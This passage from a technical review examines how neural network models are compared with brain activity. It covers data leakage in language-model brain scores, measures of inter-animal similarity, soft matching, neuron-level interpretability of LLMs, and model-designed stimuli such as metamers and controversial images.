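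Suppose a voxel's responses to the four sentences of a passage about accordions are 5, 6, 6 and 5, and its responses to a passage about bees are −2, −1, −2 and −3. A random split might put the third accordion sentence in the test set and the other three in the training set. A model that is given only which passage each sentence belongs to will predict the average of the other three accordion responses, 5.3, close to the true value of 6. It would do equally well if every word were replaced with nonsense. If the whole accordion passage is in the test set, however, the model has no accordion responses to average and can only predict the average of the training data.

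A language model's activity can serve as a passage label in the same way, because its response to a sentence depends on the sentences before it. The regression could also use this information readily, because it had many more inputs than training sentences. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 units, and the larger of the two passage experiments had 384 sentences, of which about 307 were available for training.

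Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured the leak with a model that contains no words. The model has one column for every sentence in the experiment. Each sentence has its largest value in its own column, smaller values in the columns of nearby sentences from the same passage, and zeros everywhere else. For the second of four sentences, the values in that passage's columns might be 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

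With random splits, this wordless model predicted the brain scans better than GPT-2 XL did. To find out whether both models were predicting the same part of the activity, the team also fitted them together and computed

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple model) / R² of the language model

where R² is the share of variance explained in the test data. If the simple model explains 3.5%, the language model 4%, and both together 4.5%, the simple model accounts for 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of what the language model explains. The wordless model accounted for 82% of GPT-2 XL's explained variance in the larger experiment and 63% in the smaller one. Some of this may still reflect language, since sentences in the same passage share a topic, but the two influences can't be separated in these data.

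Random splits can also reverse the results of a comparison. Early and late layers of GPT-2 XL predicted the scans best with random splits, but intermediate layers did best when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in the larger experiment and −0.76 in the smaller one. A researcher who used random splits to find the most brain-like layer would therefore have chosen one of the worst at predicting scans from held-out passages.

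### How much simple features explain

Holding out whole passages removes the leak, but a language model could still predict the scans for uninteresting reasons. With this stricter split, GPT-2 XL explained 3% to 4% of the variance. Feghhi and colleagues tested how much of that variance simpler features could explain, adding them one at a time. Each row of the table includes the features in the rows above it.

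| Features | Larger experiment | Smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Word senses (such as "mouse" the animal or the device) | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

Most of what GPT-2 XL predicted therefore required no information about how words combine. The result suggests that the regression relied mainly on the meanings of individual words, along with length and position. Because static embeddings capture those meanings, the result doesn't show that the match is merely an artifact.

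For the untrained version of GPT-2 XL, sentence length and position in the passage alone accounted for 98% of the explained variance in the larger experiment and all of it in the smaller one. Even without training, the model's representation of a sentence reflects both properties. The team computed this representation by summing the model's activity over the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words). One function in GPT-2 turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so the total grows with sentence length. GPT-2 also adds a particular vector at each position in the text, so sentences at the same position in different passages get similar totals even when those vectors are random.

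In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence accounted for all of the untrained model's score and 82% of the trained model's. For the stories, after the team corrected for the number of tests, the trained model did no better in any of the 60 brain regions than predicting the average response.

A word's position in a sentence may predict brain activity because it tracks how much meaning the reader has built up. In many of the electrodes, activity rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who made the recordings attributed this rise to the reader building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that counts words would predict the rise even if they were right. The analysis shows that these recordings can't be used to separate the effects of word position and comprehension, so a high score on them is poor evidence that a language model builds up meaning as people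 do.

### Does better prediction still mean a better match?

The same group then repeated the main comparisons with 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). They used the same three sets of recordings, held out whole passages, sentences or stories, and fitted the responses with ridge regression. An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*.

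The correlation between next-word prediction and brain scores, which was the main evidence for the 2021 conclusion, now depended on two static embedding models that predicted words poorly and had low brain scores. Among the 34 models that take context into account, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets. Transformers that read only from left to right, like GPT-2, no longer did consistently better than recurrent networks or transformers that also see the words that follow. Models that scored well on one dataset did not tend to score well on the others.

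Some of GPT-2's earlier advantage came from how researchers summarized the model's activity for each sentence. Schrimpf and colleagues had used the activity at the last token, which in the passages was always a period. With this method, left-to-right transformers did significantly better than transformers that use context from both directions in 51% of the comparisons on the passage data. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the activity over the whole sentence, this fell below 10%.

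A correlation that is not significant among 34 models could still be real but too small to detect, especially in such noisy data. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusion to these three datasets. They note that studies with more data and longer, more natural stories often find that better predictors have higher brain scores. Only one of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings had split the data at random, so the leak is also uncommon elsewhere.

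It did affect several follow-up studies on the same recordings, including *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, which argued that a model needs only about as much text as a child hears to match the brain. Under random splits, the wordless model matched a fully trained GPT-2 XL without learning from any text, so those splits can't show how much text a model needs.

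Schrimpf and colleagues have corrected a different problem in their analysis. They had given the models every passage on a topic in a fixed order, although participants read the passages in random order. On the web page for their code, they report that fixing this hardly changes the scores. The correction does not show how much the random splits matter.

### How the match develops during training

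*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), a later study that Schrimpf co-supervised, cites Feghhi and colleagues and addresses the issue of splits by holding out entire topics. In the passage data, this halved the raw scores of trained models. The scores of untrained models fell even more, but were still about half as high as those of trained models.

The team also required that scores drop when a model receives random tokens instead of the sentences people read. Regression met this requirement, but CKA did not, and it even gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones, possibly because of the small-sample bias described earlier. The team selected 128 units from each model with the same test neuroscientists use to find the language network, which compares responses to sentences and nonwords. This keeps large models from scoring higher just because they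 give the regression more predictors. With the number of units fixed, a model's size did not reliably predict its score.

They then followed eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, through training on about 300 billion tokens. They tested copies saved at 34 points in training to see when the match with the brain appeared. Averaged over five sets of recordings, the scores barely changed during the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply until about 8 billion, and then leveled off.

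The models' performance on tests of grammar, such as choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, followed a similar course and leveled off at around 4 billion training tokens. World knowledge and reasoning developed later and kept improving after the brain scores stopped rising. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly represents the structure of language, and that other brain systems handle knowledge and reasoning.

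The timing alone supports this only modestly, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will correlate. The brain scores also began to rise before the grammar scores did. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the brain scores rose first because tests scored as right or wrong miss gradual improvement. But the early rise could also come from learning what individual words mean, which accounted for much of the match in the passage data.

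*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives stronger evidence for a link with grammar. During training, three models' predictions of activity in the left side of the brain suddenly improved relative to those for the right at around 10 billion tokens, when the models also became good at grammar. Sentence length and position are unlikely to explain this change, because they were available to the models from the start. The change is also in the expected direction, since language depends mainly on the left side in most people.

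The training study also weakens the original claim about prediction. Better next-word prediction correlated closely with higher brain scores only during about the first 2 billion tokens of training. The correlation then weakened, and the brain scores leveled off at about 8 billion tokens while the models kept improving at prediction. A closer match with human reading times also correlated with higher brain scores only early in training, and in the larger models this correlation eventually became negative. Models trained on this much text predict words better than people do, and may rely on statistical patterns that people don't use.

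Researchers still disagree about why untrained models match the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that these models matched it best when they combined information across tokens and encoded word position, and attributed the match to the integration of context. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and the number of words accounted for over 98% of the variance in brain activity that the untrained GPT-2 XL explained in every dataset they tested. Holding out topics does not remove these features, because sentences on any topic have a position and a length. The explanation based on position and word count is simpler, and therefore preferable unless an untrained model predicts something beyond it.

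### What survives the controls

Trained language models can still predict brain activity for text that was not used to fit the regression, including in much larger datasets. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* used scans of 304 people listening to 27 stories, and found that GPT-2 predicted activity in many areas on both sides of the brain. Scores in auditory cortex were among the highest. GPT-2 receives text, not sound, so its success there may come partly from features such as how quickly the words arrive.

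*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models significantly predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The match also held across different model architectures and layers. It is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one language or model, but the scores provide little evidence about which kind of model processes language as people do.

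*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the correlations between models and brain scans were specific to models trained on human language, and that they remained after the number of dimensions was reduced. Having many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce these correlations.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested whether the information that predicts brain activity is useful for language. It trained models to predict brain activity poorly while preserving their ability to model text, and compared them with control models that kept their match with the brain. The altered models did worse on linguistic tasks across several combinations of models and recordings. Training models to match the brain better often improved their performance. This is better evidence of a connection than a correlation between brain scores and task performance.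 It doesn't show that brains and models process sentences in the same way, because removing information about word meanings would harm both brain scores and performance on linguistic tasks.

The evidence that the match depends on combining words is weaker, at least in the 2021 datasets. Models that use context consistently predicted the recordings better than static embeddings, but adding position and sentence length, which static embeddings lack, closed most of the gap. In the passage data, length, position and static embeddings together explained 3.2% of the variance on average, and adding GPT-2 XL and features for word sense and sentence structure raised this to 3.8%. This small difference may underestimate the role of context, since regressions with thousands of features easily overfit on only a few hundred sentences.

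The claim that the brain is optimized to predict the next word has lost most of the support it had from brain scores. In the study of three languages, how improbable each word was under the model did not explain why some layers matched the brain better than others. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes another explanation for cases where better predictors do have higher scores. Learning to predict words may be a good way to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain could use the same features without having learned them through prediction.

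Other evidence for prediction does not rely on ranking models. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* compared GPT-2's predictions with those of people guessing the next word in a story. The two correlated at 0.79 when GPT-2 could see the previous 100 words. The researchers also recorded from electrodes in the brain and reported that activity before a word began reflected a prediction of that word. This is more direct evidence than a correlation across models, but it needs a control like the one for leakage. Neighboring words in a story are related, so activity evoked by "peanut butter and" contains information about "jelly" even in a brain that makes no predictions.

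## Comparisons between individual brains as a yardstick for models

No two brains are identical, so even an excellent model of visual cortex won't match every monkey perfectly. Some researchers therefore propose that a model should resemble a monkey's brain as closely as another monkey's brain does, when both are compared with it in the same way.

The noise ceiling, by contrast, compares a brain with itself. It accounts for variation in responses to repeats of the same stimulus, but not for consistent differences between individuals. Suppose a site in one monkey has a noise ceiling of 0.9, and a regression on a second monkey's neurons predicts it with a correlation of 0.6. A network that reaches 0.54 gets 60% of the noise ceiling but 90% of the second monkey's score. Papers don't always distinguish the two standards. For example, the noise ceiling that Schrimpf and colleagues used for language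 models was a comparison between people.

### The strictest mapping that still aligns two animals

How similar two animals' neural responses look depends on the mapping used to compare them. A mapping that is too strict misses real similarity, and one that is too flexible can make different brain areas look alike. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani et al., 2025) chooses the mapping by testing what it takes to align real animals. It defines the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps responses between members of a population as accurately as possible. For example, pairing units one to one is a special case of a linear map, so it would be a better choice than linear regression if it aligned two animals just as accurately.

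Nobody can search every possible set of functions, so the team compared several familiar methods. A good one should predict an area in one subject from the same area in another, and should also keep different areas apart. To measure the separation, they took each area in each subject and computed its average dissimilarity to the same area in other subjects, a, and to all other areas, b:

silhouette score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

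Suppose a moderately flexible method gives a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, for a score of 0.57. A very flexible one might give 0.25 and 0.4, for a score of 0.38, because it makes different areas look alike. A very strict one might give 0.8 and 0.9, for a score of 0.11, because it makes even the same area look different in two subjects.

Thobani and colleagues started with simulated animals, which were copies of a network model of mouse visual cortex trained from different random seeds. Linear regression predicted one copy's intermediate layers from another's only moderately well because of the activation function, which turns a unit's summed input into its response. The inputs to corresponding layers were close to linearly related, but the responses were not. The relationship became nearly linear again at the inputs to the next layer. The team calls this repeated alternation the "zippering" effect.

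The networks used the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones toward zero. Suppose two units in one network receive inputs u = 3 and v, and a unit in a second network receives u + v. If v rises from −4 to −2, the response to u + v rises by 1.0, but the response to v rises by only 0.11. If v rises from 2 to 4, both responses rise by about 2. A linear map from the first network to the second would need to weight the response to v by about 9 in the first case and about 1 in the second.

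The team's zippering transform solves this by inverting the softplus function, fitting a linear map, and applying softplus again. It predicted the other copies much better than linear regression did. A flexible seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do substantially better, so the zippering transform's predictions were probably close to the best possible. The transform also separated the layers better than the alternatives, including RSA.

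The exact activation function of real neurons is unknown, so the researchers used an approximation. They tested it on recordings from 31 mice that had seen 118 stimuli 50 times each. It predicted a held-out mouse's responses from those of the others better than linear regression did, and linear regression did much better than soft matching, which pairs individual units. In brain scans of people who had viewed 1,000 photographs, ridge regression predicted best and zippering had no advantage, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the effect of the activation function. Soft matching was also the worst at separating brain areas in the scans, and was worse at this than regression in the mice.

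This last result conflicts with Wu and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that stricter measures separated human visual areas better than regression did. The conflict may arise because the studies used different statistics. Wu and colleagues used d′, which divides the gap between areas by the spread of the scores. For example, if the strict method above has a gap of 0.1 and a spread of 0.02, its d′ is 5. If the moderately flexible method has a gap of 0.4 and a spread of 0.1, its d′ is 4, although its silhouette score is five times as high.

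Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting activity accurately and identifying the right mechanism. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they mostly tested whether a mapping can tell brain areas apart. Distinguishing V1 from a higher visual area is probably easier than distinguishing two rival models of the same area.

### Mapping in both directions

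Neural activity in two animals' brains can be used to predict each other, so a brain-like model should both predict neural activity and be predictable from it. Regression from model to brain doesn't penalize a network for features that no brain has, but regression from brain to model does, because neural activity can't predict those features. Muzellec and Kar found that networks predicted monkeys' neural activity better than that activity predicted the networks' units.

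The team used two-way mapping to compare topographic networks, which are also trained to make nearby units respond alike, as neighboring neurons in visual cortex tend to do. When the researchers predicted human brain scans from these networks, the scores were almost the same as for ordinary networks. When they predicted the networks from the scans, the topographic networks with an intermediate spatial constraint scored clearly best. One of these had also reproduced the layout of visual cortex best in earlier work. Two-way regression separated the networks more strongly than soft matching did.

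This is good evidence that one-way regression missed a difference, but the reason for the difference is less clear. If nearby units respond alike, the network's activity may vary in fewer directions, which would make it easier to predict from almost any source. Predicting the same networks from an unrelated brain area would help test this. The researchers also acknowledge that recording only some of a brain's neurons may affect predictions from brain to model, and that they corrected for noise in the predicted responses but not in the predictors.

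Mapping in both directions does not always favor flexible methods. When the team compared four candidate models of mouse visual cortex, strict methods separated the models more than flexible methods did in the model-to-brain direction, but less in the brain-to-model direction. When the two directions were averaged, all the methods separated the models about equally well.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

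In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose using the similarity between individual brains as the standard for judging models. Alan Turing suggested judging a machine by whether people can tell its behavior from a human's. The new test also requires that a model's internal activity differ from a brain's no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

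The researcher chooses a measure, then computes the distance between every pair of animals and between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

Noise makes two brains look less alike than they are, so researchers need to correct for it in both sets of recordings. For RSA, they divide the score between two animals by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two monkeys have a raw score of 0.35 and reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.64, the corrected score is 0.35/0.56, or about 0.63.

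According to Feather and colleagues, the best models reach about 90% of the similarity between individual brains in macaque IT, in brain scans of people viewing natural images, and in mouse visual cortex. They come close in the entorhinal cortex of rodents, which supports navigation. Models fall well short in a frontal area of the monkey brain and in human auditory cortex, and have not reached the standard for language. The researchers therefore recommend building harder benchmarks for vision instead of pursuing small gains on the existing ones.

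The most obvious objection is that many of the datasets described earlier have too few animals for the rank test. With two monkeys, there is one distance between animals and two between the model and an animal. Even if both of the model's distances are larger, chance would produce that order a third of the time, so the test can never reach the usual 5% threshold. The model therefore passes the statistical part automatically, and the result depends only on comparing averages. With three monkeys, the most extreme order has a probability of 1 in 20.

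Feather and colleagues reply that every science works with finite samples, and that failing to reject a model does not prove it correct. They add that limited data can make animals look less alike than they are, which makes the test too easy for models to pass. They propose measuring how similarity between animals changes as researchers add neurons, stimuli or repeats. If the similarity keeps rising, the dataset is too small. If it levels off, the remaining differences probably reflect real variation between individuals.

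Limited recordings can also lower the scores between monkeys more than those between a model and a monkey, because researchers record only a small sample of each monkey's neurons but can measure every unit in a model. In the earlier example, the population responds equally along 300 directions, and 200 neurons are recorded from each monkey. Even if the monkeys' full populations have identical geometry, their expected debiased CKA is 0.40. A fully measured network with the same geometry would score 0.63 against either monkey. The network would seem to match a monkey better than another monkey does, so a fair test should measure only 200 of the network's units.

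Real differences between individuals cause another problem. Suppose half of the variance in each brain's responses is common to the species and half is unique to the individual. Two brains then correlate at 0.5, while a model that contains only the common half correlates at 0.71 with each of them. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a model could beat real brains by resembling an average brain. A more troubling possibility is that a model could replace the individual half with something found in no animal and still score 0.5. For models that claim to explain individual variation, Feather and colleagues suggest a stricter version of the test, in which copies of a model would have to vary as animals do.

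The test also has the weaknesses of the chosen measure, so a model can pass with CKA and fail with a stricter measure. Feather and colleagues think leaving the choice open protects against optimizing a single score, and they also accept controlled psychological experiments as measures. But an open choice also lets researchers report only the tests their model passes.

Comparisons between animals can make other criticisms of models more precise. Feather and colleagues object to the conclusion that Malhotra and Bowers drew from changing image backgrounds, because IT carries information about more than an object's category. Running the same test between two monkeys could help settle the disagreement. If one monkey's IT also predicted the other's poorly after the background changed, the networks' poor predictions would not distinguish them from a real brain.

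### Pairing units instead of rotating the space

A score that ignores rotation would rate two monkeys' neural responses as identical even if one set were a rotated version of the other. This matters if individual neurons have meaningful roles, but not if only the space their responses span is important.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, designed a measure that ignores the order of the units but not rotations. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation across stimuli between unit i of X and unit j of Y. The measure assigns a weight Pᵢⱼ to each pair of units and finds the weights that give the highest total:

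soft matching score = maximum of the sum of Pᵢⱼ × rᵢⱼ over all pairs

The weights can't be negative, and they must add up to 1/N_X for each unit of X and 1/N_Y for each unit of Y. If the systems have the same number of units, the best solution is a one-to-one pairing, and the score is the average correlation between paired units. Otherwise, some units divide their weight among several partners.

Suppose X has two uncorrelated units, and Y has two copies of the first and one of the second. Each unit in X has a weight of 1/2 to distribute, and each unit in Y can receive 1/3. All the weight of the first unit in X goes to its two copies. For the second unit, 1/3 goes to its own copy, and the remaining 1/6 has to go to a copy of the first, with which it is uncorrelated. The score is 5/6. It would be 1 if each unit in X could be matched entirely to the unit it correlates with best, but a very wide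 network would then seem similar to almost everything.

The 45-degree rotation of the square described earlier lowers the soft-matching score from 1 to 0.71, because each rotated unit correlates at 0.71 or −0.71 with each original unit. The rotation would also change the effect of damage. In the original square, silencing the first unit makes the network lose the first property but keep the second. After the rotation, the same damage leaves the network unable to tell A from D, which differ in both properties.

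Khosla and Williams tested whether trained networks have preferred axes by comparing pairs of convolutional networks while gradually rotating one network's responses toward a random orientation. Soft matching scores were highest with the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas rotation would make no difference on average if the axes were arbitrary. This happened in early and late layers, and between networks with different architectures or training images. The networks' units were therefore more alike than chance would predict, though far from identical.

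A likely reason is that the activation function operates on each unit separately. In a linear network, the next layer can undo any rotation, but setting negative responses to zero has a different effect if the responses are rotated first.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; first released in 2024) extended the question to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, and found evidence that brains and networks share some preferred axes. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* describes axes that correspond to selective responses to faces, places and food. Artificial networks also develop category-selective units, though they have no information about the categories' importance to people. This makes an explanation based on how networks compute more plausible than one based on the categories' importance for survival.

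Soft matching can also change which models look most like the brain. Khosla and Williams compared four networks with scans of four people. Linear regression barely distinguished convolutional networks from transformers, or the object-recognition pathway from the other visual pathways. Soft matching favored convolutional networks as models of the object-recognition pathway, and all four networks matched that pathway better than the others. Thobani and colleagues later found that regression in both directions separated the same networks more strongly than soft matching did, so the original regression had a problem besides ignoring individual units.

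Brains may have preferred axes even though soft matching predicts poorly between animals. Electrodes reach a small fraction of a mouse's neurons, so the closest counterpart of a recorded neuron in another mouse is probably missing from the data. In human scans, each voxel combines the activity of many neurons. But missing units can't explain the low scores in the simulated networks. Thobani and colleagues suggest a compromise that lets linear maps mix units only within limited groups, but they have not yet built it.

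### Single neurons in language models

Researchers who study how language models work internally have debated a similar question. Many came to believe that individual neurons were poor units of analysis because one neuron often responded to several unrelated things. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express the activity using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Several 2026 studies suggest that sparse autoencoders may have been unnecessary for many purposes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons were as sparse a basis as these learned features.

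*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons had seemed interpretable. The new percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on how much weight weak activations get.

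In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both when the text asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper, though the two inputs seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts still depended on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

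Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), bears more directly on rotation. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert modules of another Qwen model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A random rotation would leave CKA unchanged, but it would typically spread the activity across all the neurons in a bell-shaped distribution. The strongest 7.8% would then hold only about 38% of the total squared activity, so the same cut would remove most of it.

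This sparsity varies between models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore be harder to trace neuron by neuron, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

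There is also contrary evidence from vision. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained AlexNet's activity more completely than single neurons did and were easier to understand. This result may not apply to newer networks, because AlexNet is an old design and Cammarata reports that architectural improvements made the last layer of another early vision network much easier to interpret.

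These language-model findings don't establish that different models have neurons with the same roles, let alone that different brains do. Every neuron in two models could have one clear role, but those roles could differ between the models. Feather and colleagues argue that a mechanism found in one system should also appear in others, since it could otherwise be a quirk of that system. Soft matching between separately trained language models would be one way to check.

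## Experiments with stimuli designed from the models

In most of the brain comparisons described so far, researchers chose the stimuli without considering the models' predictions. A model can do well on such a set for the wrong reasons, because it only has to be right about familiar kinds of stimuli. A harder test is to use the model to find or create a stimulus for which it makes an unusual prediction, then check whether a brain or a person responds as predicted.

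Suppose a neuron responds only to curvature, and researchers fit an encoding model to photographs in which each object's gloss matches its curvature, both on a scale from 0 to 2. If the network represents both properties equally strongly, ridge regression will give each a weight of about one half. For a photograph with a curvature of 1 and a gloss of 1, the model correctly predicts a response of 1. It will also be right about new photographs in which the two properties match, so the usual test on held-out images can't reveal that the weight on gloss is wrong. For an image with no curvature and a gloss of 2, the model again predicts 1, but the neuron doesn't respond at all.

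### Driving neurons in monkeys

The most direct design uses a model to produce a chosen response in the brain. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in macaque area V4 in 2019, as Grujičić and Illari describe in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics to predict and control brain*. The team fitted a linear map from a vision network's units to each recording site, then used an algorithm to create images that should produce a particular pattern of activity. The goal was either to drive a site beyond its strongest response to a set of naturalistic images or to activate one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet.

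The team drove the sites with these images, which looked like abstract patterns. But images designed from a model can drive a neuron even if the model is wrong about some of what the neuron does. In the example above, the model's highest prediction is for an image with a curvature of 2 and a gloss of 2, which would also produce the neuron's strongest response. The experiment would succeed even though half of the model's weight is on the wrong property. Keeping the other sites quiet is a stricter test, because the model has to distinguish properties that excite the target site from those that excite the others.

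In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) examined how accurately models predict the response to each synthetic image. They used V4 recordings from three macaques and fitted their regressions to pictures of objects on natural backgrounds. With the network ResNet-50, predicted and recorded responses to other pictures of this kind correlated above 0.6 at 85% of the reliable sites. For the synthetic images, only 38% of sites reached that level, and 40% were below 0.4.

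When they fitted the regression to synthetic images instead, it predicted V4 responses to other synthetic images better but almost completely failed on the object pictures. The network therefore has features that can predict V4 responses to either kind of image, but the weights that work for one don't work for the other. Fitting a single regression to both kinds would help show whether one set of weights can predict both.

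Ren and Bashivan compared 38 networks and found that scores on any of the common tests of object recognition in unusual images were not a guide to which networks would predict V4 responses to synthetic images well. Networks trained to resist small, misleading changes to images often predicted these responses better, but the most resistant networks were not necessarily the best.

### Sentences that drive or suppress the language areas

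Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, applied the same idea to people. Five people each read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The team averaged the activity across the left side of the language network and across the five people to get one number per sentence. They used ridge regression to predict this number from a middle layer of GPT-2 XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the responses at 0.38, compared with a noise ceiling of 0.56.

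The researchers used this model to search about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). "Turin loves me not, nor will" was a drive sentence, and "We were sitting on the couch" was a suppress sentence. Three new people read these 500 sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. Their responses were 85.7% higher for drive sentences than for the original sentences, and 97.5% lower for suppress sentences. In four other people, who read sentences in blocks of a single type, the differences were smaller (12.9% higher and 56.6% lower).

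This is stronger evidence than the language scores from 2021. Participants read isolated sentences with the same number of words, so the model could not have succeeded by using sentence length or recognizing neighboring sentences from the same passage. The model was also tested on new people and on sentences whose predicted responses were far outside the range of the original set.

Across all 1,500 sentences, predicted and recorded responses in the three new people correlated at 0.43, and Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect model could reach 0.62. For the 1,000 original sentences alone, the correlation was 0.30 and the estimated limit was 0.39. These limits may be too low, because the team calculated them by adding noise to the model's own predictions. Ridge predictions usually vary less than the true responses, so the added noise is too large relative to them. The reliability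 of the five original participants implies a limit of about 0.46 for three equally reliable people. With that limit, the model reached 65% of the possible correlation for the original sentences, compared with 77% under the team's estimate.

The results may also depend simply on how odd the sentences were. The team had 3,600 people rate the sentences on properties such as grammaticality and plausibility. Among the 1,000 original sentences, the language network responded more to those that people rated as less grammatical (a correlation of −0.35), less plausible (−0.38) or less common (−0.41). It also responded more to sentences to which GPT-2 XL assigned low probability. A researcher might therefore drive the network fairly well just by choosing odd sentences. Comparing sentences selected by these ratings alone with those selected using the encoding model would show how much the model adds.

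The experiment provides little evidence about which language model is most like the brain, because BERT, which has a different design, also predicted responses well. In an exploratory test with two people, the researchers altered random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response, instead of searching for existing sentences. The altered sentences raised activity by 57% but failed to suppress it. Many of them had come to resemble word lists, which were not in the data used to fit the model.

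### Images that only the network recognizes

Researchers can look for metamers, which are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a model, rather than for stimuli that produce an extreme response. The term also applies to human vision, where two different mixtures of light can look like the same yellow because they affect the cells of the eye equally.

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* adjusted random noise until a chosen layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a natural image or sound. The adjusted noise is called a model metamer. In a feedforward network, the later layers depend only on the chosen layer's activity, so they also respond in nearly the same way. The study kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original. People should be able to recognize these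 metamers too if they ignore the same differences as the network. The metamers needn't look identical to the originals, because people can notice differences that don't matter for naming an object.

The participants sorted images into 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. They could recognize metamers made from early layers, which closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell with later layers and was near chance for the last ones, whose metamers often looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks, in experiments with 22 and 21 people. Two speech networks gave similar results when 20 people tried to identify a spoken word from a list of 793. People still had trouble recognizing metamers from the late layers of vision networks trained without labels or trained to rely less on texture.

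Ordinary brain scores had given little indication of this. The first five vision networks included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a Brain-Score benchmark. Across 26 vision networks, people's ability to recognize a network's metamers did not correlate significantly with its score for any of the four visual areas, after correction for the number of tests. The team also found no significant correlation when they compared 17 versions of the speech networks with brain scans of auditory cortex, where RSA and regression led to similar conclusions.

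Metamers are also a problem for encoding models. A regression based on one layer must predict nearly the same brain response to a metamer as to the original, unless it relies on the tiny differences that remain in that layer's activations. If someone sees a dog in one image and noise in the other, parts of the brain must respond differently to the two, and the regression will be wrong about those parts for at least one image. The experiments tested recognition and didn't record brain activity, so we don't know which areas the models would get wrong.

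Other networks usually couldn't recognize a standard network's late-layer metamers either. People could usually recognize the metamers that other networks recognized. Much of the mismatch between networks and people therefore comes from quirks of individual networks, which fits Chen and Bonner's finding that most of a network's dimensions are specific to that network.

Training the networks to resist misleading changes to images made their metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognize, though still harder than natural images. Resistance itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because people recognized the metamers of one version of AlexNet much more often than those of another that was about equally resistant. The first version had filters that prevent distortion when the network shrinks its feature maps, and the second had a front end modeled on V1. Yet networks with a V1-like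 front end did clearly better on Brain-Score's V1 benchmark.

One objection is that people may have quirks too, so metamers made for one person's visual system might be unrecognizable to anyone else. Researchers can't test this directly, because making the metamers requires full access to the system's responses. The team replies that several changes to the networks reduced their quirks, so a recognition system need not have them. *MAME* takes a step toward studying human metamers directly by using people's feedback to guide the search.

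Nobody encounters these metamers in daily life, so a network's failure on them may not matter to someone who only wants to predict responses to photographs. It does matter for the claim that the network and a brain recognize objects in the same way, because the differences a system ignores are part of how it recognizes things. Passing the test would be only weak evidence for that claim. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for an image is the image itself.

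### Images on which two models disagree

Metamers can show that a model is wrong, but choosing between models requires stimuli for which their predictions differ. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, created images that one model confidently places in one category and another model confidently places in a different one. For an image that model A should see as a 7 and model B as a 3, the score to maximize is

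controversy = the smallest of p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3) and 1 − p_B(7)

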